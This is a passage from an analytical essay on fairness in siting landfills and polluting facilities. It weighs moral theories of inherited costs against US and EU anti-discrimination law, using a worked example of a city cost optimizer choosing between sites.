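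The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone take a similar view of predictions. By Loi and colleagues' account, they consider an algorithm unjust if someone could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose a model of truck noise is wrong by 30% on average in Black neighbourhoods and by 10% in white ones. If a change would bring those errors to 15% and 11%, the city should make it. Lazar and Stone add that the same gap is worse in a society with deeper background injustice, and that a gap caused by injustice creates a stronger duty to act than one caused by, say, lifestyle choices.

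Their principle concerns errors in prediction, and putting a landfill next to Black residents isn't one, but the same reasoning applies. The difference between a 70% Black area and a 15% Black one matters more in a city where Black residents are already poorer and in worse health. That is true even if A is cheap because it floods, so a neutral cost doesn't make a disparity harmless. If the cost was inherited from past discrimination, the city has a further reason to act.

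### Why call an unequal distribution unfair?

Blais (1996), in *Environmental Racism Reconsidered*, finds no coherent theory in the environmental justice literature of why it would be unfair for minority communities to host a disproportionate share of polluting facilities. Markets and elections distribute most things unequally, including food, housing and medical care, and Americans usually accept the results unless they can point to a failure in the process. Blais avoids the term "locally undesirable land use" because some communities may want the facility.

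Richer places often make comparable bargains. In the 1990s, Round Rock and Austin in Texas gave up tax revenue to attract Dell and Samsung, and few outsiders asked whether they should be allowed to. A poor town has no revenue to spare, so it may offer to accept risk instead. Blais wants critics to explain why the town shouldn't be free to do so.

One of Blais's examples is the hazardous waste landfill at Emelle in Sumter County, Alabama, one of the four landfills that GAO studied. The county's population, which was 69% Black, had fallen by more than 40% between 1940 and 1980 as farming declined. The landfill employed over 400 people, 60% of them from the county, and state law guaranteed the county at least $4.2m a year from a tax on the waste. There was also a good neutral reason for choosing the site: it lies on about 700 feet of dense chalk that protects the groundwater, and the Environmental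 Protection Agency had named it one of the ten most suitable in the country.

The evidence that Sumter County benefited from its landfill is stronger than the evidence that its residents freely chose it, though much of the evidence on benefits comes from testimony by the landfill company's director of government affairs. Blais quotes Robert Bullard, who reports that no Black resident of the county held public office or sat on the board that recruited industry. Blais accepts that such exclusion would make it doubtful that the decision reflected what residents wanted. The problem may be common. Blais cites a count in which only one of 21 operating commercial hazardous waste landfills was on a site chosen since 1976, so officials chose most of the sites when Black voters in the South had only recently gained effective protection of their right to vote, or did not yet have it.

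Blais traces the county's farm economy to the plantation system of slavery. If that past helps explain why a toxic waste landfill looked like an opportunity, the deal could have improved residents' lives and still taken advantage of an old wrong.

### When cheap land helps both sides

If companies have to pay residents for permission to pollute, pollution will end up near the people who ask for the least money. Banzhaf (2011), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Justice*, considers this sensible when people ask for less because they don't have asthma. It is harder to accept when they ask for less because they are poor.

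In the landfill example, the 1,000 residents near A would each pay $1,000 to avoid the landfill, and those near B would each pay $2,000. Suppose they would also accept those amounts as compensation. If the city builds at A and gives each resident there $1,200, it spends $12.2m in total. Building at B and giving each resident there $2,000 would cost $13.5m. By choosing A, the city saves $1.3m, and each resident near A is $200 better off than without the landfill.

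Paying the neighbours is essential. If the company buys A's land for $4.0m and pays nobody else, only the buyer and the seller have agreed to anything. The neighbours have to live with the smell, and the low price of the land is no evidence that they are willing to.

The fairness of even a paid bargain depends on how the parties came to their positions. If banks had lent fairly, A's residents might have been richer and asked for $1,600 each, and the land would have cost $5.0m.

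| Correction | Total at A, with payment | Total at B, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.0m | $13.5m |
| Land price only | $13.0m | $13.5m |
| Residents' asking price only | $12.6m | $13.5m |
| Both | $13.6m | $13.5m |

Redlining makes A a cheaper site for the landfill by lowering both the price of land there and the payment residents would accept for their consent. An analyst who corrects only the land price would still put the landfill in A.

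Residents also need to know what they are agreeing to. Been (1993), in *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?*, cites a study in which 62% of recent buyers of homes near a hazardous waste site hadn't known about the site when they bought, although local rules required sellers to disclose it. A vote can also be doubtful evidence of consent. In March 1995 the Mescalero Apache tribe in New Mexico voted to negotiate with about thirty utilities over storing nuclear waste, for benefits it expected to reach $250m. The tribe had rejected the idea a month earlier, and some opponents alleged bribery and coercion. Blais presents the vote as a sign that communities may want such facilities, but agrees that the allegations, if true, would undo that reading.

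The ability to move also matters, and landlords who ignore Black renters limit it. Blais acknowledges this discrimination but argues that people with few options don't gain when somebody removes one, so the remedy is to fight the landlords' discrimination and leave the landfill alone. That is a good argument against banning a facility that residents have asked for. It is much weaker when officials or an optimizer chose the site, because the landfill was never one of the residents' options.

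Hellman and the defenders of the market disagree partly about what to compare the outcome with. A's residents can be better off with the landfill and the $1,200 than they are today, and still worse off than they would have been with fair lending. A company can reasonably say that it can't be expected to make up for past unfair lending every time it buys land. A city has less of an excuse, especially if its own zoning or neglect helped to lower the price.

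### What fair siting could mean

Calls for fair siting often leave "fair" undefined. Vicki Been set out seven theories of fairness, which differ in how much they depend on the past.

| Theory | What it would require | Role of history |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | Each neighbourhood hosts its share, or faces an equal chance in a lottery | None |
| Compensation | Neighbourhoods that avoid a facility pay the one that hosts it | None |
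| Progressive siting | Better-off neighbourhoods host or pay more | Needed only if the aim is to redress past wrongs |
| Equal vetoes | Neighbourhoods get equal numbers of chips and bid them to keep facilities out | None |
| Users pay | People who benefit from a facility bear its full cost | None |
| No intentional discrimination | Officials don't pick a site in order to burden a racial group | Only how officials made this decision |
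| Equal concern | The process gives every neighbourhood's interests the same weight | Matters when prices or criteria carry prejudice |

Many of these theories partly answer Blais. If every neighbourhood should bear an equal share, ten landfills in mostly Black areas are unfair whether the cause was redlining, floods or chance. A lottery between A and B would cost the city $0.25m more on average than always choosing A, and would not require anyone to research loan files.

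But a simple standard can be hard to carry out. Been points out that an equal spread among neighbourhoods doesn't help the family living next to a facility. Some places have no suitable land, and politically powerful neighbourhoods can influence what counts as suitable. Costs can also rise a lot. Been cites a study of hazardous waste plants and transport routes around Albany, New York, in which the cheapest plan raised inequity by 110%, measured by the greatest risk any neighbourhood faced.

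Spreading facilities out can also hurt the poor residents it is meant to help if the result is fewer services. After New York City adopted "fair share" rules in 1990, Mayor David Dinkins proposed replacing large homeless shelters with 24 smaller ones around the city. The chosen neighbourhoods protested, and a panel Dinkins appointed recommended that the city stop providing shelters itself and leave them to charities.

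The idea of equal concern comes closest to distinguishing inherited costs from neutral ones. Been imagines two otherwise similar sites, one twice as expensive as the other. If the expensive site has an ocean view, officials can choose the cheaper one without slighting anybody. If the sites are identical and the price gap comes only from the race and class of the people nearby, officials who count land values bring society's prejudice into the decision.

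Been's example involves prejudice in today's prices, but the same reasoning applies to a discount left by past lending. It doesn't justify ignoring the land price altogether. If distance explains $1.5m of the $2.0m gap between A and B, that part is like the ocean view and should stay in the calculation. Siting criteria need the same check. Officials often rule out sites that would affect historic landmarks, which is fair only if they have been as willing to list buildings in poor districts as in rich ones.

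### Two equally poor neighbourhoods

A further case separates theories that depend on history from those that don't. Suppose Site E is beside a mostly white town that became poor when its mine ran out. The site has the same land, transport costs and nearby population as A, and its residents are as poor and unhealthy as A's. The only difference is that discrimination made A poor.

Spreading landfills equally, compensating residents or holding a lottery would treat A and E alike. Hellman's principle gives the city a reason to choose E, because a landfill at A would extend an earlier wrong. That seems a reasonable way to break a tie. If the city gave this reason great weight, though, E's residents would get one landfill after another because nobody wrongfully caused their disadvantage. Been makes the related point that rules protecting only racial minorities would send a disproportionate number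 of facilities to poor white communities.

Past discrimination is therefore better used to supplement a standard based on present burdens than to replace it. The city can first ask how much each place already bears and how badly another facility would hurt it, then count past discrimination as an extra reason to spare A. The arguments here don't determine how much that extra reason should count. Moving the landfill to B costs $0.5m, or $500 for each person spared near A, and someone who thinks that worthwhile might not pay $5,000 per person.

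### Choosing a remedy

Correcting the land price fits Been's idea of equal concern and the narrower reading of Hellman's principle. With A's land valued at $5.0m, the city picks B and spends $0.5m more. The correction stops past discrimination from deciding the site, but it doesn't compensate the families who lost money through redlining. It also doesn't help A's residents if the discount was too small to change the choice.

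The idea that facilities should be spread equally supports a limit on facilities per area, without any evidence about the past. Alabama, for example, allows only one commercial hazardous waste treatment or disposal site per county. Limits are particularly useful against the cycle in which each facility makes the next one cheaper. When the city needed four facilities and each lowered nearby land prices by 10%, all four went to A at a total cost of $41.8m. With a limit of two per neighbourhood, each area would get two, at a total cost of $44.0m, about 5% more. But a limit doesn't protect A from its first landfill, and a countywide limit doesn't affect which neighbourhood gets the site.

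The argument from mutual benefit supports compensation. The $0.5m that the city saves by choosing A isn't enough to give 1,000 people $1,000 each. The people around B could make up the difference by paying $500 each, which is far less than the $2,000 the landfill would cost each of them. Many environmental justice advocates consider such payments immoral, because they ask poor people to take risks that others can afford to avoid. The city could pay A's residents the $2,000 each that B's residents would want, so that they weren't paid less for being poor. Been warns that a rich neighbourhood would understate that figure unless it faced a real chance of getting the facility. The city must also decide who gets the money, because landlords may say they have already absorbed the tenants' loss through lower rents, and future tenants will also live with the landfill.

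Banzhaf favours reducing poverty itself, and argues that redistributing income would probably help poor people more than improving their surroundings. Blais would attack housing discrimination directly. Both remedies could help people harmed by discrimination who don't live near a landfill. Been acknowledges that moving facilities away could hurt poor tenants, because land in their neighbourhoods may become more valuable and their rents may rise.

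But the city must still site the landfill fairly, even if wider reform is also needed. Been compares this with schools, which a government must run without discrimination even if employers will later discriminate against the pupils. The city could build at A and promise to spend the $0.5m it saves on repairing nearby homes, but if the promise isn't part of the siting decision, a later council can cancel the repairs while the landfill stays.

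## What must be proved in law?

Residents near Site A can have a strong moral complaint and still lose in court, because each law requires different proof. The US Constitution requires proof that officials acted at least partly because of race. Some civil rights laws let residents start by showing an unequal effect, which the decision-maker must then justify. Those laws cover housing and jobs better than landfills, and since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from enforcing them.

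### A landfill beside a high school

Bullard had gathered the Houston figures for *Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management Corp* (1979), a lawsuit by city residents to stop a landfill 1,700 feet from Smiley High School, which had mostly Black pupils and no air conditioning. The residents asked a federal judge to suspend the state health department's permit before a full trial. To win that, they had to show they were likely to prove intentional discrimination.

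One of the plaintiffs' theories was that the department made a practice of approving waste sites in minority areas. The judge ruled that this depended on who lived around each site "on the day that the sites opened". Been later applied the same principle to the research. Of the 17 sites operating with the department's permits, 14 had opened in census tracts where minorities made up at most half the residents, and the judge saw no pattern of discrimination. But the opinion doesn't give the share of Houston's tracts that fit this description. If 95% did, the fact that only 82% of the sites (14 of 17) opened in them would suggest that minority areas had received more than their share.

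The other theory relied on the history of all the city's waste sites and the events around this permit. About 68% of the sites were in the eastern half of Houston, where 62% of the city's minority residents but only 27% of its white residents lived. The judge compared census tracts instead and found almost no disparity, since tracts with an above-average minority share made up 42.5% of the city's tracts and had 42.3% of its sites.

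The judge recognized that census tract figures could mislead. One site in a mostly white tract was next to Riceville, a Black community, and the judge wrote that the outcome would be "quite different" if most such sites were like it. Mohai and Saha measured this boundary problem decades later. The judge also wanted to know how companies found their sites, since a short list of suitable places would make the choice less suspicious even if many minority residents lived there. A city that uses an optimizer could answer that question by disclosing its list of candidate sites.

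County officials had refused a permit for almost the same spot in 1971, and the plaintiffs pointed out that the school had since changed from mostly white to mostly minority. The judge called the new permit "unfortunate and insensitive" and would have refused it, but did not find enough evidence of intent to discriminate. Been notes that an appeals court affirmed the decision in 1986.

### What counts as evidence of intent

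The Houston judge was following the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build integrated low-income housing in a Chicago suburb, but the suburb refused to rezone the land, which it had reserved for single-family houses since 1959. Minority residents made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the people whose incomes qualified them for the housing.

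The Court held that an unequal effect is rarely enough by itself. Plaintiffs must show that race was a motivating factor, though not necessarily the only or main one. Judges can infer this from where the burden falls, earlier official decisions, the sequence of events, departures from the usual procedures or criteria, and what officials said or wrote at the time. For example, the Court said that a sudden zoning change after the village learned of the housing plan would have been suspicious. The village won because it had followed its usual procedures.

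An optimizer's runs can provide the same kind of evidence. Suppose the first run picked Site C, in the neighbourhood that is 5% Black, and the council reserved C for houses a week later. That would look much worse for the city than if C had been zoned residential for decades. But it isn't enough that the city knew the landfill would burden Black residents. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, another 1979 case, the Supreme Court required proof that officials acted because of the effect on a group, not just in spite of it.

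If residents prove that race was a motivating factor, *Arlington Heights* lets the city try to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. For example, if officials deliberately used the delay forecast because it favoured sites in Black neighbourhoods, the city could rerun the optimizer with measured delays. Site A is still cheaper than Site B in that rerun, so the city could argue that it would have put the landfill at A anyway.

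History has a narrower role in this test than in the moral argument. The Court was mainly referring to earlier official actions "taken for invidious purposes". Redlining by private banks in the 1930s is weak evidence of what the city's planners wanted in 2026. The city's own racial zoning would be more relevant, but today's planners could still be basing their decisions on price without sharing their predecessors' aims.

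A Georgia landfill case, *East Bibb Twiggs Neighborhood Ass'n v. Macon-Bibb County Planning & Zoning Commission* (1989), shows how hard it is to prove discriminatory intent. In June 1986 the commission refused a private landfill because of truck traffic and noise near homes, then approved it five weeks later after a rehearing. The site's census tract was about 61% Black. The court found no discriminatory intent, partly because the only other landfill the commission had approved was in a tract that was 76% white. The plaintiffs replied that both tracts were in a county district that was about 70% Black. Two landfills are too few to show whether there was a pattern.

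The court also stressed that the commission could only respond to applications, not look for sites. That is a reasonable argument about the commissioners' motives, but it doesn't explain why companies applied for the sites they did. If past discrimination made land cheap in Black districts, companies would apply there, and a commission that judged each application on its merits could still put most landfills there.

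Residents of St. James Parish, Louisiana, have sued the parish, accusing it of steering industrial plants into majority-Black districts for decades. A trial judge dismissed the main claims as too late because the parish had adopted its land-use plan in 2014. In April 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit revived the case, accepting that the residents had alleged a continuing practice rather than one old decision. The court did not decide whether the parish discriminated. Its ruling suggests that a city that reruns the same siting policy every few years can't necessarily treat the policy's origins as too old to matter.

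### When an unequal effect is enough

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even without proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded many Black workers who had gone to inferior segregated schools. The company had not run those schools, but it still lost because it couldn't show that its requirements measured ability to do the jobs.

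Duke Power's diploma requirement was like an inherited cost, since past discrimination affected who could meet it. But the diploma was a poor measure of job performance, while the price of Site A's land is exactly what the city will pay, so the city's rule would be easier to defend.

Courts usually divide a disparate-impact claim into steps. If such a law applied to the landfill, the steps would look like this.

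| Step | Who usually has to prove it | Landfill example |
|---|---|---|
| A particular policy causes an unequal effect | Residents | Picking the lowest total cost puts the landfill where 70% of neighbours are Black |
| The policy serves a valid interest | City | It saves $0.5m |
| Another option would serve that interest with a less unequal effect | Residents | Site B, where 15% of neighbours are Black |

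The burden of proof in the last step matters because the city has the data, while residents may not know that Site B was on the list or what it would have cost. *Racial Dimensions of Property Value Protection Under the Fair Housing Act* (Prakash, 2013) describes a 1977 appeals ruling that required the defendant to show that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The Environmental Protection Agency took a similar approach in its 1998 guidance on complaints about state pollution permits. *Land Use Regulation and Environmental Justice* (Arnold, 2000) points out that this approach conflicted with the traditional division of the burden.

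The result also depends on how the city's interest is defined. If the interest is paying the lowest price, only Site A serves it, and no alternative can succeed. If it is disposing of the waste safely at a reasonable cost, Site B also serves it, for about 4.5% more. A search for near-optimal alternatives is useful evidence only under the second definition. If courts let defendants define their interest as minimum cost, the last step would be almost meaningless for an optimizer.

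### Disparities the defendant did not create

The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas group had accused Texas of allocating too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. The Court limited these claims, however, holding that a statistical gap isn't enough unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes it. This requirement, which the Court called "robust causality", is meant to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create".

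The Court added that a developer's decision to build in one place rather than another may not be a policy at all, and that causation is hard to prove because many factors affect such decisions. A city that chose one landfill site by hand could make both arguments. They are weaker for a city that uses the same optimizer and objective for every facility, because that is a standing policy and rerunning the optimizer can show what it causes.

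The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applies a stricter causation test than the Supreme Court, according to *Discriminatory Effect* in the Pro Bono Desk Manual, a legal guide from Loyola University New Orleans. A plaintiff there must show either that a change in how the defendant enforced the policy caused the disparity or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected.

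Suppose a landlord refuses tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and 80% of local voucher holders are Black. The refusal excludes mostly Black tenants, but it isn't why most voucher holders are Black. Under the stricter test, the tenants could lose before the landlord had to give a reason for the policy. Residents near Site A would have the same problem, since the neighbourhood was already 70% Black when the optimizer chose it.

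In *Pleading for Housing Justice*, Morris-Sammons (2025) argues that this causation requirement has left courts with an analysis "devoid of history". I find the criticism persuasive for the Fifth Circuit's stricter version, which would be hard to reconcile with *Griggs* because Duke Power didn't create the educational gap between its Black and white workers either. The Supreme Court's own wording is easier to defend, because a defendant can cause an unequal burden without having caused the underlying inequality.

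### Is low cost a neutral justification?

In *Inclusive Communities* the Court said that businesses must have latitude to consider market factors, and listed cost among the legitimate concerns of zoning officials. A low land price would therefore probably count as a valid interest, even if past discrimination had helped to lower it. The Fair Housing Act also lets appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected traits. The Court's example of such a factor is a neighbourhood's schools, which past discrimination may also have affected.

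Prakash challenges a related justification, the protection of property values. Zoning to protect the value of single-family houses spread in the early twentieth century, partly as a replacement for openly racial rules. Towns have since given the same reason for keeping out low-income housing, and courts have differed over how much proof to demand. In a 1974 case about Black Jack, Missouri, an appeals court rejected the justification because apartment complexes around St. Louis hadn't lowered the value of nearby houses. In 2006 another appeals court didn't ask for comparable evidence when it upheld a verdict for Fresno, California, which had cited the expected effect on neighbouring property values.

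The argument is about keeping people out, so it doesn't directly show that buying cheap land for a landfill is suspect. The price of Site A is in a contract, while a fall in house values is a prediction about how buyers will react to new neighbours, and they may react out of prejudice. But an optimizer can also be set to protect property values. Suppose the city counts lost house value as a cost, the landfill would lower the value of nearby homes by 10%, and there are 400 homes around each site.

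| | Average home | Lost value | Land and transport | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | $100,000 | $4.0m | $11.0m | $15.0m |
| Site B | $250,000 | $10.0m | $11.5m | $21.5m |

Site A's advantage grows from $0.5m to $6.5m because its homes were already cheap. Prakash's history matters a great deal here, because the objective gives more protection to neighbourhoods whose home values past policy had supported.

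Prakash also describes a town that benefited from a low price it had helped create. In 2002 Mount Holly, New Jersey, declared a neighbourhood called the Gardens blighted. About 46% of its residents were African American and 29% Hispanic. The township planned to demolish all 329 homes, then began buying and knocking down houses, which left the remaining residents among vacant lots and debris. In 2007 it offered about half what homes just outside the Gardens sold for. Its appraiser criticized a higher valuation for ignoring the redevelopment zone. Under England's no-scheme principle, valuers would have had to disregard a fall in value caused by the scheme.

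An appeals court ruled in 2011 that the Gardens residents had shown an unequal effect. It accepted the removal of blight as a legitimate aim and sent the case back to consider less discriminatory alternatives. The parties settled before the Supreme Court could rule. The case suggests that a court could accept the saving from an inherited land cost as real, then ask whether the city could have achieved its purpose another way.

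The Fair Housing Act may not apply to landfills, however. Prakash found in 2013 that plaintiffs who used it to argue that polluting facilities perpetuated segregation had so far failed. Courts were reluctant to read a law about obtaining housing as protecting the value or surroundings of homes people already had.

### Who can still bring a claim?

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 seemed to offer a better route. It prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including those of most state agencies that issue pollution permits. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies had also adopted rules against unequal effects. Under the EPA's 1998 guidance, residents could complain to the agency and sue in federal court at the same time. The EPA could consider the combined burden of several facilities, even those with different owners,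 and a state that refused to change a permit risked losing federal funds.

Arnold notes that the EPA's guidance never clearly defined a disparate impact, and that Congress blocked money for new investigations until the agency finished a final version. Arnold would rather have residents help write zoning rules before any company applies. In a study of 31 census tracts in seven cities, Arnold found that poor, mostly minority tracts had more industrial zoning than rich, mostly white ones.

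Then the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce the rules on unequal effects, which left enforcement to the government. The case concerned Alabama's decision to hold driving tests only in English, but the ruling applied equally to permits. Residents could still sue over intentional discrimination. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the rules on effects were valid.

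In April 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told all agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and told the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending every agency's Title VI rules on discriminatory effects. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its rules on 10 December without first asking for public comment. It deleted the general ban on methods with discriminatory effects and removed the words "or effect" from the provision on choosing sites for facilities. The U.S. Department of Transportation, whose grants pay for highways, has since made a similar change.

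The Justice Department mainly argues that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, so agencies had no authority to forbid more. It also argues that liability for unequal effects pushes organizations to consider race and balance outcomes, which may itself violate the Constitution. The first argument has support in *Sandoval*, where the Court said the rules prohibited conduct that the statute permits. The second depends on how an organization responds. A city that banned landfills wherever more than half the residents are Black would be using race directly, and courts would examine the ban very strictly. A limit on the number of facilities in any area doesn't use race, and the Court encouraged race-neutral remedies in *Inclusive Communities*.

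The department considered the objection that studying effects can uncover hidden intent. It replied that outcome data can still help to prove intentional discrimination. That reply doesn't address inherited costs, where the present decision-maker may have no bad intent to uncover.

As of December 2026, residents who object to a landfill therefore have little chance of using federal law unless they can prove intent. The executive order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact housing claims under it. States can go further than federal law. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It covers employment, so it wouldn't help the neighbours of a landfill.

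### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. The defendant therefore has to show that the practice was necessary, whereas American plaintiffs usually have to find the better alternative.

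The closest case to facility siting is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015. An electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't easily read them, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The Court accepted that preventing fraud could be a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to check whether less restrictive methods would work and whether the harm to residents was disproportionate. It also held that a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could rely on the Race Equality Directive. By that reasoning, Site A's white neighbours could complain too.

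In sex discrimination cases, the Court of Justice has said that saving money can't by itself justify unequal treatment. If national courts applied the same principle to race, the $0.5m saving at Site A would be a weaker defence in Europe than in America. But the directive covers only certain fields, such as employment, education, and goods and services. Unlike the electricity meters, a landfill may not be part of a service to the residents, so the directive might not apply to it.

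### Which findings would help in court?

The table gives my reading of how each test would treat the kinds of evidence that siting researchers and auditors produce, assuming the relevant law covers the facility.

| Finding | US proof of intent | US disparate impact | EU indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas around old facilities are heavily minority today | Weak without figures from the opening dates | Not enough without a policy that caused it | Useful if the practice continues |
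| The chosen site has a higher minority share than other suitable sites | A starting point | Strong evidence for the first step | Strong evidence of disadvantage |
| Race stops predicting siting after controlling for land price | Helps the defendant | Doesn't refute a challenge to the use of price | Doesn't refute a challenge to the use of price |
| Replacing a proxy with a measured cost moves the facility | Useful if officials chose the proxy because of race | Strong evidence of cause and against the justification | Strong evidence that the proxy was unnecessary |
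| Private redlining lowered the land price | Weak, because others did it | May help the defendant on causation | Not needed to show disadvantage |
| A slightly dearer site burdens fewer minority residents | Weak | Central to the last step | Central to necessity |

The same regression can therefore help the planners in a case about intent and be irrelevant in a disparate-impact case. In the earlier example of 200 plots, the racial gap disappeared once the regression included price. In a case about intent, that supports the planners' claim that they followed the price. In a disparate-impact case, the residents are challenging the decision to follow the price, so controlling for price removes the effect they are complaining about.

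Evidence of redlining can hurt the case of residents harmed by it. If they prove that private banks caused the whole discount on Site A's land, the city can answer that it didn't create the disparity. In an American court, evidence that the city's own zoning or neglect caused part of the discount would help the residents more, even if the banks caused a larger part.
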